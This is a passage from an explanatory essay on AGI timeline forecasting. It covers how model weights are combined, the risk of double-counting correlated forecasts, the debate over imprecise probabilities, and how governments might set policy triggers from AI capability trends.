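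The combined forecast depends heavily on the weights. One Epoch AI staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 42% and semi-informative priors 50%, which implies a 46% chance of advanced AI by 2100. A colleague gave them 83% and 8%, which implies about 69%. The 2089 median therefore partly reflects the staff's subjective judgments, though each model's calculation is explicit.

Scaling the weights to 100% also hides the possibility that every model is wrong. Suppose someone thinks biological anchors has a 10% chance of being essentially accurate and the other four models have 10% between them. After scaling, biological anchors has a weight of 50%, and the 80% chance that none of the five is accurate is lost. The rule from Ord and colleagues would keep that 80% and require a fallback for it. Epoch AI warns readers not to take the weights literally as probabilities and describes them as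 rough measures of relative trustworthiness. The weights can therefore rank the five models without showing how much to trust the best one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The judgment-based forecasts already draw on the models, so choosing a date between the 2089 and 2045 medians would count some of the same evidence twice. The clearest case is Cotra, who appears in both groups.

In the earlier example, a forecaster gives 40% weight to a model's estimate of 50% and arrives at 29%. If someone else then averages the forecaster's 29% with the model's 50%, they get 39.5%, which is what the forecaster would have said after giving the model 70% weight. The average counts the model twice, so the model gets more weight even though nobody has found a reason to trust it more.

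Forecasters also influence each other and the models. A commenter on the early 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues first placed his own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked his numbers and found they were close to Lifland's for the automated coder. Kokotajlo set one of his own inputs, the doubling time of coding uplift, partly by deferring to colleagues. A survey of all these people would provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence than answers.

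Statisticians can calculate how much less. Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. If each forecast typically misses by ten years, the average of five independent ones would miss by about 4.5 years, but the average of these five would miss by about 8.2. More forecasts of the same kind hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.6 even a thousand of them are worth only 1.7 independent ones. A single new forecast with unrelated errors would add more than the other 995.

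Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors about AGI are, because none of the forecasts can be checked yet. Organisers could estimate the correlation for near-term questions by seeing whether the same forecasters err in the same direction. The 2022 tournament on existential risk suggests the correlation is high for AI, since superforecasters and experts both greatly underestimated AI's progress on the same four tests.

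Sarma and colleagues write that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that this consistency across independent methods "strengthens the signal". They rate the shift as highly robust evidence of the direction of timelines, but rate the robustness of specific dates as low. They warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can cause "correlated errors". They also cite as support an "independent" European assessment that reviewed the same evidence.

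The agreement between the models and the surveys counts for something because they rest on different observations. The models moved largely because compute and algorithms had measurably grown faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed, while survey respondents more likely reacted to what new AI systems could do. The forecasts are not fully independent, though, because faster growth in compute probably helped produce those systems, and many people on prediction markets follow both the surveys and the models. The agreement shows that informed people read recent progress as a reason to expect AGI sooner. It is weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in the 2030s, because all the methods could share a mistaken assumption, such as that current approaches can reach AGI.

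A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, described by Ord and colleagues, gives an example of more independent support, because each of its arguments covers cases in which the earlier ones are wrong. The first argument is that any tiny black holes produced there would decay at once. The second is that stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, in which case those that cosmic rays produce would already have shown whether they were dangerous. The third is that, even if both of these arguments failed, dangerous black holes would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

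Few timeline models support one another in this way. Suppose two models each have a 60% chance of being unsound. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 36%. If the second model is 90% likely to fail whenever the first does, the chance is 54%, and the second model adds little. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE are roughly in this position, because both estimate the requirement for AGI with Cotra's method.

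### Whether a single probability claims too much

The 29% in the earlier example came from three numbers the reader had to choose. If the reader's trust in the model could reasonably be from 20% to 60%, and the fallback from 5% to 25%, the answer ranges from 14% to 40%. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has debated the point with the modellers, argues that in such cases the evidence supports only the range.

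DiGiovanni doesn't object to probabilities for unprecedented events, but he argues that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. AGI forecasters get almost no such feedback, their question is far more complicated, and well-informed people still disagree about it. Success in forecasting elections shows that people can be precise about elections, but not that they can be as precise about AGI. DiGiovanni thinks the range of reasonable probabilities should widen as events become less like the ones forecasters have a track record on.

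Such a range is different from a wide timeline. In August 2026, Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles for the automated coder were more than forty years apart, but his median was still a single date, January 2030. DiGiovanni would ask why the median should be 2030 when 2028 or 2036 might have seemed just as reasonable.

Forecasters reply that novelty is a matter of degree, and that people have made reasonable forecasts of increasingly unfamiliar events. They also object that a range without a median is harder to use or score. A person who answers "10% to 90%" to every question can hardly be wrong. Lifland thinks it usually helps to force oneself to name a number, even an intuitive one.

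Whether a range of probabilities is precise enough depends on the decision. Suppose a government can spend $20 million now on a measure that will prevent $100 million of damage if AGI arrives by 2030, and is worthless otherwise. The measure is worth its cost if the probability is above 20%. The government should therefore buy it if the range is 25% to 50%, and should not if the range is 5% to 15%. A range of 14% to 40% includes the 20% threshold, so it doesn't settle the matter, and the government still has to choose.

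DiGiovanni's argument is a convincing criticism of precision. If a change of wording can move a survey's answer by 20 percentage points, the difference between 29% and 33% can't mean much. The argument is a weaker reason to withhold the number, because the government in the last case would learn more from "about 29%, and reasonable people could say 14% or 40%" than from the range alone. Given alongside the number, the range shows how easily the decision could change, which is close to what titotal wanted from plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

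### Choosing a forecast for a decision

The law school applicant needs a probability to act on. An all-things-considered forecast is best for this because it can include everything the forecaster knows, from a model's results to the chance of a war. It deserves more weight if the forecaster has studied several models and states how far they adjusted the results. The applicant should also look for forecasters who reason differently, because averaging five forecasters from the same circle adds little.

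A government that wants to know what chip limits would do needs an explanatory model, and should use its estimate of the delay more than its date. In the chip export example, halving the growth of training compute delayed AGI by 2.2 years if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and by 3.3 years if researchers needed the chips for experiments. A panel can help here. If its members think it 60% likely that experiments need the chips, the expected delay is

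0.6 × 3.3 + 0.4 × 2.2 ≈ 2.9 years

The panel judges which set of equations is right, which its members may know something about from their own work, and the consequences follow from the equations. The 2.9-year figure still depends on one of the two models being adequate. Neither model includes how companies would react, so the government should also ask the panel about that.

For some decisions, an early warning is more useful than a date. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observable events that would make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. They suggest that safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do, while employment policy changes can wait for effects on the labour market. They think yearly assessments would be too slow where AI could advance quickly.

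Trend lines are well suited to setting such triggers, because they forecast the same quantities that researchers measure. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law, and wants it in force before AI systems reach a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. If horizons double every four months, two years contain six doublings, so the legislature has to start at

2,000 / 2⁶ ≈ 31 hours

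If horizons double every three months, a legislature has to start work when they reach about eight hours. METR's measurements were already unreliable at 31 hours in the first half of 2026, so a legislature that waited for a clear reading could easily start too late. It would do better to watch several signs, including how much AI research the companies have automated, and to start when any of them crosses its threshold. This would lead to some false alarms, but drafting a law that turns out not to be urgent does little harm compared with needing one that nobody has begun to write.
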